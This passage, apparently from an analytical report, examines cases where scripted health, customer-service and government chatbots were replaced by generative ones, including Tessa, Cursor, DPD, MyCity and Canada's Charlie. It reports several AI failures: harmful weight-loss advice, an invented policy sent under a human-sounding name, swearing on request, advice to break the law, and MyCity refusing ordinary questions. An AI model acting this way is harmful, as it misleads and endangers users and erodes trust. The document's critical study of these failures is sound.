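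NEDA said that Cass never told it about the generative feature and that it would not have approved one. If so, this was a silent update, and NEDA could not have known to order a new test. It could still have found the change by reading transcripts, which would have taken about ten hours a month, based on the researchers' earlier review. Fitzsimmons-Craft, who had helped set up that review, was no longer involved in Tessa's development by 2023.

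Cass said that its contract with NEDA covered the change. This could be true even if NEDA didn't know about the change, since a contract can permit upgrades without requiring the supplier to announce them. NEDA would then have agreed, perhaps without realizing it, to let Cass replace a tested script with a different kind of system under the same name. But TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice* quotes Thompson as saying that the arrangement left "zero opportunity for generative programming", which contradicts Cass. The press accounts don't quote the contract, so it is hard to say who read it correctly.

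Cass's account changed too. Thompson quoted Rauws as saying that the company was still trying to work out how "a closed system" had delivered such content. In The Wall Street Journal's *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023), Rauws said that some Cass chatbots had generative AI but did not say whether Tessa was one of them. He later confirmed that the 2022 rollout had included Tessa. Cass's account may have changed because the company had lost track of which clients' chatbots had the feature.

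The snack advice of October 2022 is a separate puzzle. Rauws said that it was "pre-scripted language, and not related to generative AI". Fitzsimmons-Craft said that her team didn't write it and that it was not part of their program. There are three ways this could have happened:

- Cass and the researchers are both right, and the text came from somebody else's script. The platform served many clients, and *Using Psychological Artificial Intelligence (Tess) to Relieve Symptoms of Depression and Anxiety* mentions a health system that had adapted it to support weight management in adolescents with signs of prediabetes. Swapping chips for fruit would be ordinary advice there. This is only a guess at the source, but it would mean that unvetted text was reaching Tessa's users without any generative model.
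- Cass is wrong, and the model wrote the text. The generative feature was then visibly failing about seven months before Maxwell's test.
- The researchers are wrong, and the text was theirs. Their script did include a session on healthy eating, so this isn't absurd. It would mean that expert review had let dieting advice through.

I think the third explanation is the least likely, because the team had read its own transcripts so closely. Whichever is true, the complaint was a good reason to ask Cass for a list of every reply Tessa could send. If the generative feature was already running, Cass could not have produced the list, and NEDA would have learned of the change.

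The origin of such language greatly affects how it can be repaired, although Ostroff was right that it makes no difference to the person harmed. An operator can permanently delete a bad line from a script, but deleting or blocking one generated answer does not stop the model from writing a similar one later. Rauws said that Cass fixed flaws less than an hour after users pointed them out. By his account, the company had already fixed one bad generated answer in early 2023, but Tessa was recommending calorie deficits by May.

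### Which checks failed

The five checks on a scripted system worked reasonably well for Tessa at the time of its trial, but most of them no longer applied by May 2023.

| Check | Scripted Tessa | Tessa in May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts have read every reply | Yes, for the researchers' script | No, the new feature composed replies |
| A study has measured how users fared | Yes, in 700 women at high risk | No, the trial did not cover the new feature |
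| The version in use is the one people tested | Broadly yes | No, Cass had changed it in 2022 |
| The system discusses only chosen topics | Mostly, through eight set conversations | No, it gave weight-loss plans on request |
| Staff have tested the route to a person | Partly, and keywords did set off false alarms | Unclear, and NEDA was closing its helpline |

Cass's update accounts for the first four failures in the table. Yet Tessa kept the reputation it had gained from the trial. In the week before the takedown, NEDA was still citing tests on 700 women as evidence for the chatbot on its website. *All in the Name of Artificial Intelligence*, a later commentary, cites an eating disorder chatbot suspended in 2023 as proof that flaws can occur despite "validation through randomized controlled trials". That chatbot is almost certainly Tessa, in which case the example doesn't quite fit, because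 no trial had tested the version that failed.

Of the checks, the handoff gets the least attention in the press coverage. Tessa's crisis module, which sent users to a hotline when it recognized certain keywords, may have kept working. But the researchers had also relied on NEDA's helpline for people who were too ill for a prevention program. Closing the helpline removed that option whether or not Tessa followed its script.

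The researchers have returned to scripted chatbots. WashU's *Eating disorder chat tool could improve access to care* describes their plan to test a new rule-based chatbot, "not generative AI at this stage", on the platform of a company called Wysa. They plan to test it with about 800 people who have eating disorders and are not in treatment, so this time the participants are the people the tool is meant to treat. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (Sharp, Marini and colleagues, 2026) reports that eating disorder specialists in those two countries have also put a rule-based chatbot, JEM, into public use.

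### Florence, SARAH and Koko

The World Health Organization (WHO) openly replaced a scripted health assistant with a generative one. During the pandemic it ran Florence, an animated health worker that gave basic information about Covid-19, vaccines, tobacco, healthy eating and exercise. In April 2024 it launched a successor, SARAH, which spoke eight languages. Hospital + Healthcare's *WHO launches AI-powered digital health promoter prototype*, a reprint of the launch announcement, says SARAH ran on "generative AI rather than a preset algorithm or script" and presents this as a way to give more accurate responses.

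Within three weeks of SARAH's launch, Fortune (2024) reported on its "blundering answers". WHO had been candid from the start that SARAH was a prototype and had asked researchers to study it, but members of the public were already using it for health information.

Little has been published about the testing. WHO's *S.A.R.A.H* page mentions "iterative evaluation" but gives no error rate, sample size or comparison with Florence. It stresses that the project drew on validated WHO materials, but, as with Cass's authoritative sources, this doesn't show whether the system's answers were accurate. SARAH is no longer in active public use, and the page doesn't give a reason, so it would be wrong to assume that WHO withdrew it over the errors. Without a measurement of Florence, this record can't show whether users were better or worse informed after the replacement.

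Koko, a mental health nonprofit, was criticized in January 2023 for using GPT-3, an early LLM, with people who sought counseling and expected to talk to a person. According to Vice, its founder, Rob Morris, said that people were disturbed by the "simulated empathy" once they learned that they had been talking to a bot. The objection he described was to who had written the messages, not to the quality of the advice, so a reviewer who scored Koko's transcripts for accuracy and safety could have passed every one without detecting the problem.

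### How often Tessa failed

A single genuine transcript proves that a failure can happen. For Tessa there were several, from people who tested it separately, and the supplier confirmed that a generative feature was running, which is strong evidence about the mechanism. Thorbecke's *National Eating Disorders Association takes its AI chatbot offline* reports that Thompson at first blamed "bad actors" trying to trick the chatbot. But Conason said she had typed the kinds of things her own clients struggle with, and a user can ask an eating disorder chatbot about weight without trying to trick it.

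The rate is another matter. Thompson told The Wall Street Journal that Cass had found about 25 unhealthy messages among the 25,000 exchanged that weekend, or 0.1%. There are several problems with this figure:

- "Exchanged" probably includes users' own messages. In the 2020 transcripts Tessa sent about two messages for each one it received, and at that ratio the share of its replies that were harmful would be 0.15%.
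- Harmful replies cluster in conversations. Maxwell's alone may account for several of the 25, so the figure doesn't tell us how many people got bad advice.
- Cass did the counting, and had an obvious interest in a low number.
- Many of that weekend's users had come to test Tessa after reading the news. Among people who asked about losing weight, the rate could have been far higher than 0.1%, and among ordinary users it could have been lower.

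The earlier record doesn't settle it either. Thompson said that 5,200 people had used Tessa before that weekend without complaints to NEDA, which overlooks Ostroff's complaint of October 2022. That same week she gave Gizmodo a figure of 2,500 users (*Eating Disorder Helpline Takes Down Chatbot After Its Advice Goes Horribly Wrong*). Complaints are also an especially poor measure here, because a person with an eating disorder may welcome advice on cutting calories. Thompson described the 25,000 messages as a 600% increase, which implies a normal volume of about 3,600. If the 0.1% rate had applied on ordinary weekends, Tessa would have sent three or four harmful messages each weekend, and these could easily have gone unreported.

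I wouldn't put much weight on a comparison between the updated Tessa and the script. Chan and colleagues found no seriously bad replies in their last 26,305 lines of user messages, which by the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 8,800. The updated Tessa's rate of 25 in 25,000 looks at least roughly nine times as high. But the earlier users were mostly following a course, while many of the later ones were asking about diets, and the reviewers in 2020 had no scoring guide or measure of how well they agreed. A fair estimate would need a random sample of ordinary users' conversations from before and after the update, scored by the same people.

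Public cases are also a biased sample of failures. Tessa's failure became public because Maxwell recognized the advice as harmful, kept screenshots and had an audience. The scripted Tessa had once praised a user for planning not to eat, and we know about that mainly because the researchers looked for such replies and published what they found.

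## Case reports from customer service

Press coverage of failed customer service bots tends to mix three problems: customers lose money or time by acting on a wrong answer, companies cut the staff who could have corrected it, and customers dislike the bot. Scripted bots can cause all three, and in several of the best-known cases it is unclear whether the bot was generative.

| Company | Earlier service | Was the bot generative? | Main problem |
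|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada, 2022 | Unknown | Unknown, but probably not | A wrong answer cost a customer money |
| DPD, 2024 | Chat with an older "AI element", plus staff | Almost certainly | Swearing, and no route to a person |
| Cursor, 2025 | Unclear, but the replies seemed to come from a person | Yes | An invented policy |
| Commonwealth Bank, 2025 | Call center staff | Unknown | Job cuts while calls were rising |
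| Klarna, 2024–2025 | Mostly outsourced staff | Yes | "Lower quality", which Klarna did not define |
| Woolworths, 2026 | A scripted assistant from 2018 | Disputed | Odd remarks, probably scripted, and wrong prices |

### Air Canada and liability for wrong answers

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, describes a wrong answer from a chatbot on Air Canada's website. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares on November 11, 2022, the day their grandmother died. The chatbot said that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But it also linked to a page stating that Air Canada gave no bereavement discount once travel was complete.

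Moffatt also phoned the airline, and an agent said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. There was no evidence that the agent corrected the mistake by explaining the rule about timing. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for $794.98 and $845.38 and applied for a partial refund on November 17, which the airline refused. In February 2023 one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said Air Canada had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot.

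The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. To win, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed them a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

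Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. (The damages should have been $670.88, because the decision contains two addition errors of $10 each.)

The Air Canada chatbot's error more likely came from an out-of-date or badly worded script than from a generative model. Air Canada never told the tribunal how the chatbot worked, but Moffatt used it almost three weeks before ChatGPT's release, when few companies had put generative models in front of customers. The airline's plan to update the chatbot after one bad reply also suggests that it used stored text that somebody could edit. If so, the missing check was a comparison of each stored reply with current policy. Later coverage nevertheless often presents this as a case about generative AI. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025),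 for example, describes a chatbot that "made up a refund policy".

A company's legal responsibility for a bot's answers may not depend much on whether the bot is scripted or generative. Sookman (2024), a legal commentary, describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools, and Business Law Today notes that the ruling is not a court decision. If other tribunals follow it, a company that replaces a script with a generative model will be as responsible for the model's wrong answers as it was for the script's.

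A company that replaces its script with a generative model may find it harder to show that it was careful. The tribunal in *Moffatt* required only reasonable care. A company with a script can show who approved each sentence, while one with a generative model has to rely on test results and monitoring. *Moffatt* doesn't settle whether an error rate of, say, 1% would count as reasonable care, because Air Canada's main defense of its accuracy was that the correct rule appeared on another page.

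### Cursor's invented policy

In April 2025, a generative model misled customers of Cursor, a coding assistant made by the startup Anysphere. Users found that switching between devices logged them out. Those who emailed customer support got a reply from "Sam" calling the logouts "expected behavior" under a new login policy. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that there was no such policy and that a bot had written the email.

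The error became public when a user posted about it on Hacker News and Reddit, and some customers said they were cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a cofounder, apologized for an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot". Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* reports that Truell traced the logouts themselves to a bug in the software's session management.

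It isn't clear that Cursor had a vetted script before this, so the case is better evidence about the risks of replacing people than of replacing scripts. A support worker would usually know whether the company had announced a new policy, or could ask a colleague. Sam's reply may also have delayed the repair, since customers who believe a fault is a policy have little reason to report it. A scripted bot with no reply about logouts would not have helped, but customers would have known they still needed an answer.

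Cursor kept using AI for support and began labelling the bot's emails. The labels stop the bot from passing as a person and may make customers more careful, but they don't make its answers more accurate. By December 2025, an internal AI help desk was also handling 80% of employees' support tickets, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk*. This use is safer because employees can ask a colleague whether a surprising policy is real.

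### Unsuitable replies at DPD and Woolworths

In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in Britain, used the delivery firm DPD's chatbot to try to find a missing parcel. When it couldn't help, Beauchamp asked it to write a poem criticizing the company and then to swear, and it did both. Fortune (2024) quotes DPD as saying that an error had occurred "after a system update" and that it had immediately disabled the chatbot's "AI element". Gregory (2024), in *Delivery firm’s AI chatbot swears at customer and criticises company*, also reports that DPD turned off only part of the service.

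DPD didn't call the system generative, but a stored script could hardly have produced an original poem on request. It is unclear what the update changed. According to TechInformed, DPD said it had run an AI element in the chat successfully "for a number of years", alongside human customer service. The update may have added a generative model to an older classifier or broken the guardrail on an existing model. In both cases, DPD lost control over the bot's topics and wording, and a short set of rude test messages after the update would probably have exposed the problem.

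The swearing embarrassed DPD but did not harm Beauchamp, whose own complaint was that the chatbot could neither give any information about the parcel nor transfer the conversation to a person (Boyle, 2024, *DPD customer service chatbot swears and says company is 'worst delivery firm'*). Scripted bots have trapped customers in the same way for years. Starting January 1, 2027, California will require businesses to try to connect such customers to a person within 15 minutes or call them back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). DPD's partial rollback stopped the swearing, but there is no sign that it improved transfers to a person.

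Customers of Woolworths, the Australian supermarket chain, blamed AI for remarks that a person had probably written. In February 2026, callers reported that its phone assistant, Olive, was talking about its mother and her "angry voice". When another caller gave their birth year, Olive said that its uncle, "one of the 1st ever fuel cells", was born that year, and then asked for a postcode.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1393* links the remarks to an upgrade that used Google's Gemini model. Mediaweek's *Woolworths reins in AI helper 'Olive' after unhinged 'mother' chats* quotes a different account from Woolworths, which said that a team member had written the birthday responses several years earlier and that it had now removed them. The article also reports that the Google upgrade had not yet launched. Woolworths had an interest in protecting its new AI project, but its account fits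 the evidence better, because a fixed joke triggered by a date of birth would produce exactly the exchange about the uncle.

These lines went wrong even though someone at Woolworths had written them. A joke that customers enjoyed in 2018 can sound like deception to a caller in 2026 who is trying to work out whether they are talking to a person. The lost check was a regular review of old text.

Olive also gave wrong prices for basic items, which could cost shoppers money. Uri Gal, a professor of business information systems, discusses both faults in the University of Sydney's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (2026). He describes Olive as powered by an LLM and suggests that a weak connection to live price data could explain the wrong prices. If Gal is right, Olive was a hybrid system with separate faults in its scripted and generative parts, and deleting the old jokes would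 not have corrected the prices.

In some failures, the type of system is even less clear. In January 2025 Virgin Money apologized after its chatbot told off a customer for typing the word "virgin" (Hogg, 2025, *Virgin Money chatbot tells off customer who typed word 'virgin'*). A list of banned words could have caused this, either in a scripted bot or in the guardrail around a generative one.

### Job cuts at Commonwealth Bank

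In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI "voice bot". According to ITPro, the bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union, which represents the staff, disagreed. It said in *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* that calls were increasing, the bank was offering overtime, and team leaders were having to answer phones. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

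The bank reversed the cuts in August. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant. The 45 workers could keep their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or take the redundancy payment.

The two sides' claims about calls could both be true, because a bot can handle 2,000 calls a week that staff would otherwise have taken while the total number of calls still rises. But even the bank's own figure looks too small to justify the cuts. Those 2,000 calls would fill 45 full-time jobs of 38 hours a week only if each call took about 51 minutes of staff time.

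This case is poor evidence about generative models. The bank was testing a generative chatbot called Hey CommBank at the time, but neither the bank nor the union identified the voice bot as generative in their statements. No one reported that the bot had given wrong answers. The mistake was in the staffing forecast, and the workers who answered the phones noticed it first. Because the bank changed its mind within weeks, it could still offer those workers their old jobs.

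### Klarna's return to hiring

Klarna, a Swedish company that offers "buy now, pay later" loans, had a generative assistant in use for much longer before it changed course. The assistant, built on OpenAI's technology, took over chats that human agents, many of them outsourced, had handled. Its launch figures were impressive. According to the company's announcement, reprinted in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats in its first month*, the assistant:

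- held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats
- did the work of 700 full-time agents
- matched human agents on customer satisfaction
- cut repeat inquiries by 25%
- resolved customers' problems in under 2 minutes, compared with 11 before

These figures are hard to reconcile. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million conversations would take about 420,000 hours, or 600 hours in one month for each of 700 agents, nearly four times a normal working month. Perhaps the 11 minutes included waiting, or agents handled several chats at once. Many of the assistant's conversations may also have been short ones that would never have reached an agent, in which case the time saved partly reflects easier questions.

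In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". Klarna began recruiting support staff again so that customers could always reach a person. Ivanova reports that Klarna had only two new agents at that point, both freelancers, and still called itself "AI-first". According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, the new remote workers were meant to replace Klarna's existing outsourced agents, so the company had never relied on the assistant alone.

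Siemiatkowski gave no measurement of the lower quality. One circulating explanation is hallucination. Goldman quotes Amiram Shachar, the head of a security company, as saying that Klarna changed course after complaints about hallucinations. But when the technology writer Gergely Orosz tested the assistant in 2024, it repeated Klarna's documents exactly and quickly passed him to human support. Orosz found it "underwhelming" but praised its lack of hallucinations. One person's test can't rule out rare errors, but Shachar gave no examples, so his claim remains unproven.

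The good launch figures and the later complaint about quality may both be accurate. Most customers probably ask simple things, such as when a payment is due, so their ratings largely determine the average satisfaction score. A customer with a disputed debt who can't reach anyone competent would barely change it. An operator could detect such a problem by reporting results separately for difficult cases, which Klarna's announcement didn't do.

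Klarna's move back toward human customer service seems to have continued. In February 2026, Siemiatkowski said that a growing share of the company's staff would be supporting customers (Mukherjee, 2026, *Sweden's Klarna surpasses $1 billion in fourth-quarter revenue*).

Other companies have rehired staff after AI-related cuts, but Bussewitz (2026), in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants*, writes that it is hard to tell how common this is. According to TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026), some studies found that roughly a third of companies that tried to replace workers with AI had rehired some of them or regretted the decision. That figure combines rehiring with regret, and it covers many kinds of work besides customer service.

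### Surveys of customers

Surveys confirm that many people dislike customer service bots, but they reveal little about whether generative bots are worse than scripted ones. The research and advisory company Gartner surveyed 3,566 business and individual customers in February and March 2026. Gibson (2026), in *Customers are not forgiving of chatbots after a negative experience*, gives the main results:

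- 49% would have been willing to use a chatbot if the company had provided one.
- 7% had used a chatbot or digital assistant in their most recent contact with customer service.
- 27% would try a chatbot again after a bad experience.
- 87% considered access to a human agent essential when a company uses generative AI for customer service.

Eric Keller, a Gartner analyst, attributes the gap between 49% and 7% to customers' bad experiences. That is plausible, but the 49% said what they would do if the company had a chatbot, and some of them probably dealt with companies that didn't. The 7% amounts to only about 250 people. The 27% also measures intentions, and customers who swear off chatbots may still use one when the phone line is closed.

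Parloa, a company that sells AI agents for customer service, commissioned a survey of 1,001 US adults. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI Agent* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that more than half had tried to get around a chatbot. Asked for their biggest frustration, 25.9% chose a bot that doesn't understand them, 22.8% long waits on hold and 13.4% repeated transfers. About 85% said they would be very or somewhat likely to embrace an automated system that solved their problem nine times out of ten. The last result suits Parloa's business, but most of the others don't, which makes those results a little more credible.

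Neither set of results compares customers' experience before and after a company changed its system. Customers often can't tell a scripted bot from a generative one, and they have long complained that scripted bots misunderstand them. They may also remember a recent bad experience better than several routine ones. Prices, staffing and waiting times also change while a company introduces a new bot, so even a fall in one company's satisfaction scores wouldn't prove that the bot caused it.

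A company could isolate the effect by randomly sending some customers to the old system and the rest to the new one during the same weeks, then comparing how many problems each solved and how many serious errors each made. The public accounts of Klarna and the other cases here contain no such comparison.

### Deployments with better results

Some companies report that customers are happier with the new system. Lunar, a Nordic online bank, says that 80% of customer sessions now end without a transfer to a person. In the bank's own measurements, 70% of those sessions get the highest satisfaction rating. Its technology chief, Rolf Njor Jensen, says in *Kunderna gillar AI:s bemötande bättre än det mänskliga* (Andersen, 2026) that this share is higher than when people handled every session.

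That comparison favors the AI because the sessions that end without a person are probably easier, while staff used to answer the hard questions too. Suppose 70% of all sessions that ended without a transfer got the highest rating. Those would be 56% of all sessions (0.8 × 0.7), so the overall share of top ratings would be between 56%, if no transferred customers gave the highest rating, and 76%, if all of them did. To know whether satisfaction rose, we would need the ratings from transferred customers and the old figure for all sessions.

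A session can also end without the customer having received a correct answer. Moffatt's chat with Air Canada's bot ended without a transfer, and he might well have reported being satisfied if surveyed that afternoon. So might anyone who believed Sam's email about Cursor's login policy. Klarna's 25% drop in repeat inquiries is better evidence of success, because customers with an unsolved problem often come back, but it doesn't account for those who gave up or never discovered that the answer was wrong. It would be more convincing alongside an expert review of a random sample of the answers.

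L'Oréal has used AI to help its customer service staff, which keeps a person in the conversation. One of its advisers used to click through about 15 screens over 10 minutes to issue a discount code, and can now do it by typing a prompt. PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) reports that the tools have cut the time spent on each case by 64%. That figure measures speed, so it doesn't show whether advisers make fewer mistakes. But an adviser who sees the wrong code on the screen can correct it before the customer gets it, a chance nobody had with Sam's emails.

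## Audits and trials of government chatbots

Government chatbots are better documented than company ones because auditors can demand an operator's data and some government teams publish their trial results. The documented cases include a generative chatbot that contradicted a city's own website, a scripted one that often gave wrong tax information, and two generative services that their operators tested in stages.

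### New York's MyCity chatbot

In October 2023, the City of New York announced the MyCity chatbot to give business owners "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages" (City of New York, 2023). It ran on Microsoft's Azure AI service. The pages stayed online, so the chatbot supplemented the city's approved text with summaries.

Reporters tested the chatbot five months later. The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law*, published in March 2024, lists wrong answers on several subjects. The chatbot said restaurants could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids. It also said employers could take workers' tips, and suggested that funeral homes could conceal their prices. When Rosalind Black, housing director at Legal Services NYC, tested the chatbot, it told her that landlords could lock out tenants and charge any rent they liked.

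The chatbot had once told a reporter, correctly, that landlords had to accept tenants who pay with housing vouchers. When ten members of The Markup's staff asked the same question, it told all ten that landlords didn't have to. With ten wrong answers out of 11, the 95% confidence interval for the chance of a wrong answer runs from 59% to almost 100%. (A confidence interval is the range of true values that fit the result reasonably well.) The 11 answers are therefore enough to show that the chatbot usually got this question wrong at the time, but not how often it was wrong overall, because the reporters chose the subjects.

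The city's own website correctly said that refusing such tenants had been illegal since 2008, with some exceptions, according to Quartz. Zhou Yu, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Brick Underground that a chatbot may fail to match a question to the right content or may generate inaccurate text. Users couldn't tell which had happened, and the MyCity chatbot often didn't link to a page that would have shown the mistake.

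The city kept the chatbot online but changed its disclaimer. It had originally warned that the chatbot "may occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content". The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) reports that the city's new disclaimer called the chatbot "a beta product" and told people to double-check its answers and not to use them as legal or professional advice. City staff could approve the disclaimer's wording but not the chatbot's replies, and when a reporter asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it answered yes.

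At a panel that same month, Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, had brought up the Air Canada case and said that a government could not risk losing people's trust "even one time". After the article, Mayor Eric Adams promised to fix the problems, and some answers changed. When Brick Underground asked on April 11 whether landlords had to accept vouchers, the chatbot replied that it didn't know, which is safer than a wrong answer but less useful than the city's website.

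### How New York counted accurate answers

The New York City Comptroller published an audit of the Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity system on December 30, 2025, more than two years after the chatbot's launch. Auditors asked the chatbot whether a restaurant could put its trash five feet from its property line. It replied that it had no information and could discuss only city government topics, but gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" or reordering the words of a question about summer camps could also change the response. The auditors thought this inconsistency would be hardest on people with learning disabilities or limited English.

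By 2025 the chatbot's most visible fault was refusing questions it should have answered. The city's technology office had reviewed 48 such questions and found that the chatbot had not answered 23 of them, including one about who the mayor was. The refusals may have been a side effect of the earlier repairs, since The Markup later wrote that the city seemed to have limited the kinds of questions the chatbot would take.

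The technology office reported that the chatbot's accuracy was over 95% every week. The auditors found that the office had divided by the number of "recorded" prompts instead of the number of questions people asked. When all questions were counted, accuracy in August 2025 ranged from 84.8% to 92.7%. If the office's figure for the worst week was 95%, its count left out about one question in nine. The office had also excluded replies that its staff marked "Room for Improvement".

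The two sides also disagreed about users' ratings. People asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 and rated only 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. The New York City Comptroller reported that 71% of raters were dissatisfied, while the technology office put negative feedback at about 2.25% of all responses. Both percentages seem to come from the same 50 ratings, since 50 is 71% of 70 and about 2.3% of 2,200. They differ because the office counted everyone who gave no rating as satisfied, while the auditors counted only people who rated an answer, and annoyed users may be more likely to do so.

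The auditors didn't publish a scored random sample of answers, which would have settled both arguments, and they cautioned that their test results could not be generalized to all of the chatbot's answers. They recommended red teaming, but the office rejected this and the audit's six other recommendations. It said that it already did such testing, and gave as evidence a one-page summary of a test from 2023.

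In early 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said that cutting it could save about half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* reports that by February 4 the city had taken it down and was directing visitors to NYC.gov. The rollback was easy because the old pages had stayed online, but it came 22 months after the first article and required a change of mayor. According to a spokesperson, a member of Mamdani's transition team suggested the cut after seeing the news coverage, so the city's weekly accuracy reports apparently played no part. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that by August the city had only partly carried out recommendations on its wider oversight of AI that the state comptroller made in 2023.

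### Charlie and the six test questions

The Canada Revenue Agency's scripted chatbot, Charlie, was neither accurate nor cheap. Nardi (2025) reports in *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* that people had asked it over 18 million questions since 2020 and that it had cost over 18 million Canadian dollars, about a dollar a question. Most of the money went to salaries.

The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025) reports that auditors asked the agency's chatbot, Charlie, six questions, two each on individual taxes, benefits and business taxes. Charlie answered two accurately, while publicly available AI tools answered five. At a committee hearing, a member of Parliament asked how the government's specialized tool could be worse than one anybody can use.

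According to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #10 for Public Accounts in the 45th Parliament*, Auditor General Karen Hogan partly explained the result by saying that the agency had loaded Charlie only with general information about personal income tax, so it struggled with business questions. A script that answered every question on its subject correctly and no others could also have scored two out of six. That may be what happened here, but Hogan didn't say which two questions Charlie got right. Even if it was, it wouldn't have helped the thousands of people who asked Charlie about business taxes in 2025.

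Six questions are also too few to measure accuracy precisely. Charlie answered two correctly, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 78% for its accuracy. For the AI tools, the interval is 36% to 99.6%. If auditors had asked 60 questions and Charlie had answered 20 correctly, its interval would have narrowed to about 22% to 47%. These calculations treat the questions as a random sample of what people ask, but the auditors picked two from each area.

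The two intervals overlap widely, and a direct comparison is also inconclusive. Charlie and the AI tools faced the same six questions, so only the questions that one side alone got right can show a difference between them. In the best case for the AI tools, there were three of these and the tools got them all right. If the two sides were equally good, one side or the other would win all three by chance one time in four. The AI tools probably were better, given how little Charlie had to draw on, but six questions are weak evidence for it.

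The agency's own testing is stronger evidence that Charlie performed poorly. The agency told Parliament that the chatbot's measured "accuracy threshold" was at one time 70%, which Nardi takes to mean that testers got wrong answers 30% of the time. The auditors' result is consistent with that figure, because a chatbot that is right 70% of the time would get two or fewer of six questions right in about 7% of such tests. The auditors' six questions therefore don't establish that Charlie's accuracy was only a third. But even 70% is poor, because people wrote all of Charlie's replies and could have checked them.

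### The people on the phone

Charlie's users could instead call the agency, though they might not reach an agent. Auditors placed 167 calls between February and May 2025. Agents answered general questions about individual taxes accurately 17% of the time, compared with 56% for questions about benefits and 54% for questions about business taxes. It is unclear from these figures whether agents were more or less accurate than Charlie, because Charlie's true accuracy could be anywhere between 4% and 78%.

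The 17% was also the agents' worst result. The auditors also listened to 153 recordings of real calls, in which agents were right on half of the general questions about individual taxes and 93% of the questions about a caller's own account. The 50% figure is probably based on about eight calls, judging by the percentages the Office of the Auditor General of Canada published. Only around 20% of all answered calls were about general matters, and Charlie couldn't discuss anybody's account, so it couldn't replace an agent for most callers.

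The agency reviewed its agents' work, but accuracy and completeness counted for 9% of an agent's performance score, while handling time and keeping to the schedule counted for 45%. Replacing these agents with a model would therefore remove less supervision of accuracy than one might assume from the fact that their work was reviewed.

### Charlie's generative replacement

The generative version of Charlie scored about 90% in the Canada Revenue Agency's tests before its release in November 2025. The agency's *CRA responsiveness doubled as the 100-Day Service Improvement Plan reaches completion* (2025) adds that the new version could handle more complex questions from businesses, where the script had been weakest.

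A rise from 70% to 90% would cut wrong answers by two-thirds, but the agency hasn't published its test questions, so readers can't confirm that this happened. The true improvement could be larger if the agency tested the new chatbot on a wider range of subjects, or smaller if it tested on easier ones. Running both versions on the same questions would have shown how much the chatbot improved.

Nobody seems to have measured the chatbot's accuracy in live use afterwards. On the page about its chat services, the agency gives no accuracy figure and tells people to use the chatbot's information at their own risk. The agency told Parliament that only a review of all transcripts could give an exact figure, which is hard to reconcile with its policy of not storing the chatbot's chat history. It may have kept transcripts at first, or whoever drafted the answer may have assumed that it did.

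The chatbot can hand a conversation over to a live agent, who receives a summary of it so far. But according to the Canada Revenue Agency, its live chat agents don't take questions about business income, rental income or capital gains, and people who need help with those subjects still have to phone. A wrong answer on any of these subjects could be expensive.

That fall, the agency rehired or kept about 1,250 staff, and the share of callers it answered rose from 35% to more than 70%. Because it changed staffing and the chatbot in the same months, its overall service figures don't isolate the chatbot's effect.

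### Canada's AI Answers trials

AI Answers, the Canadian government's service for questions about any federal program, went through three trials before a wider release. The Canada.ca Experience Office invited visitors from more web pages in each successive trial.

| | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | June–July 2025 | October–November 2025 | December 2025–January 2026 |
| Pages with an invitation | 2 | 12 | 112 |
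| Questions | 1,763 | 2,866 | 3,222 |
| Share marked | 13% or 45% | 35% | 36% |
| Accuracy | 94% | 95% | 96.7% |
| "Golden" answers | 66% | 80.5% | No figure given |
| Positive feedback | 88% | 77% | 65% |

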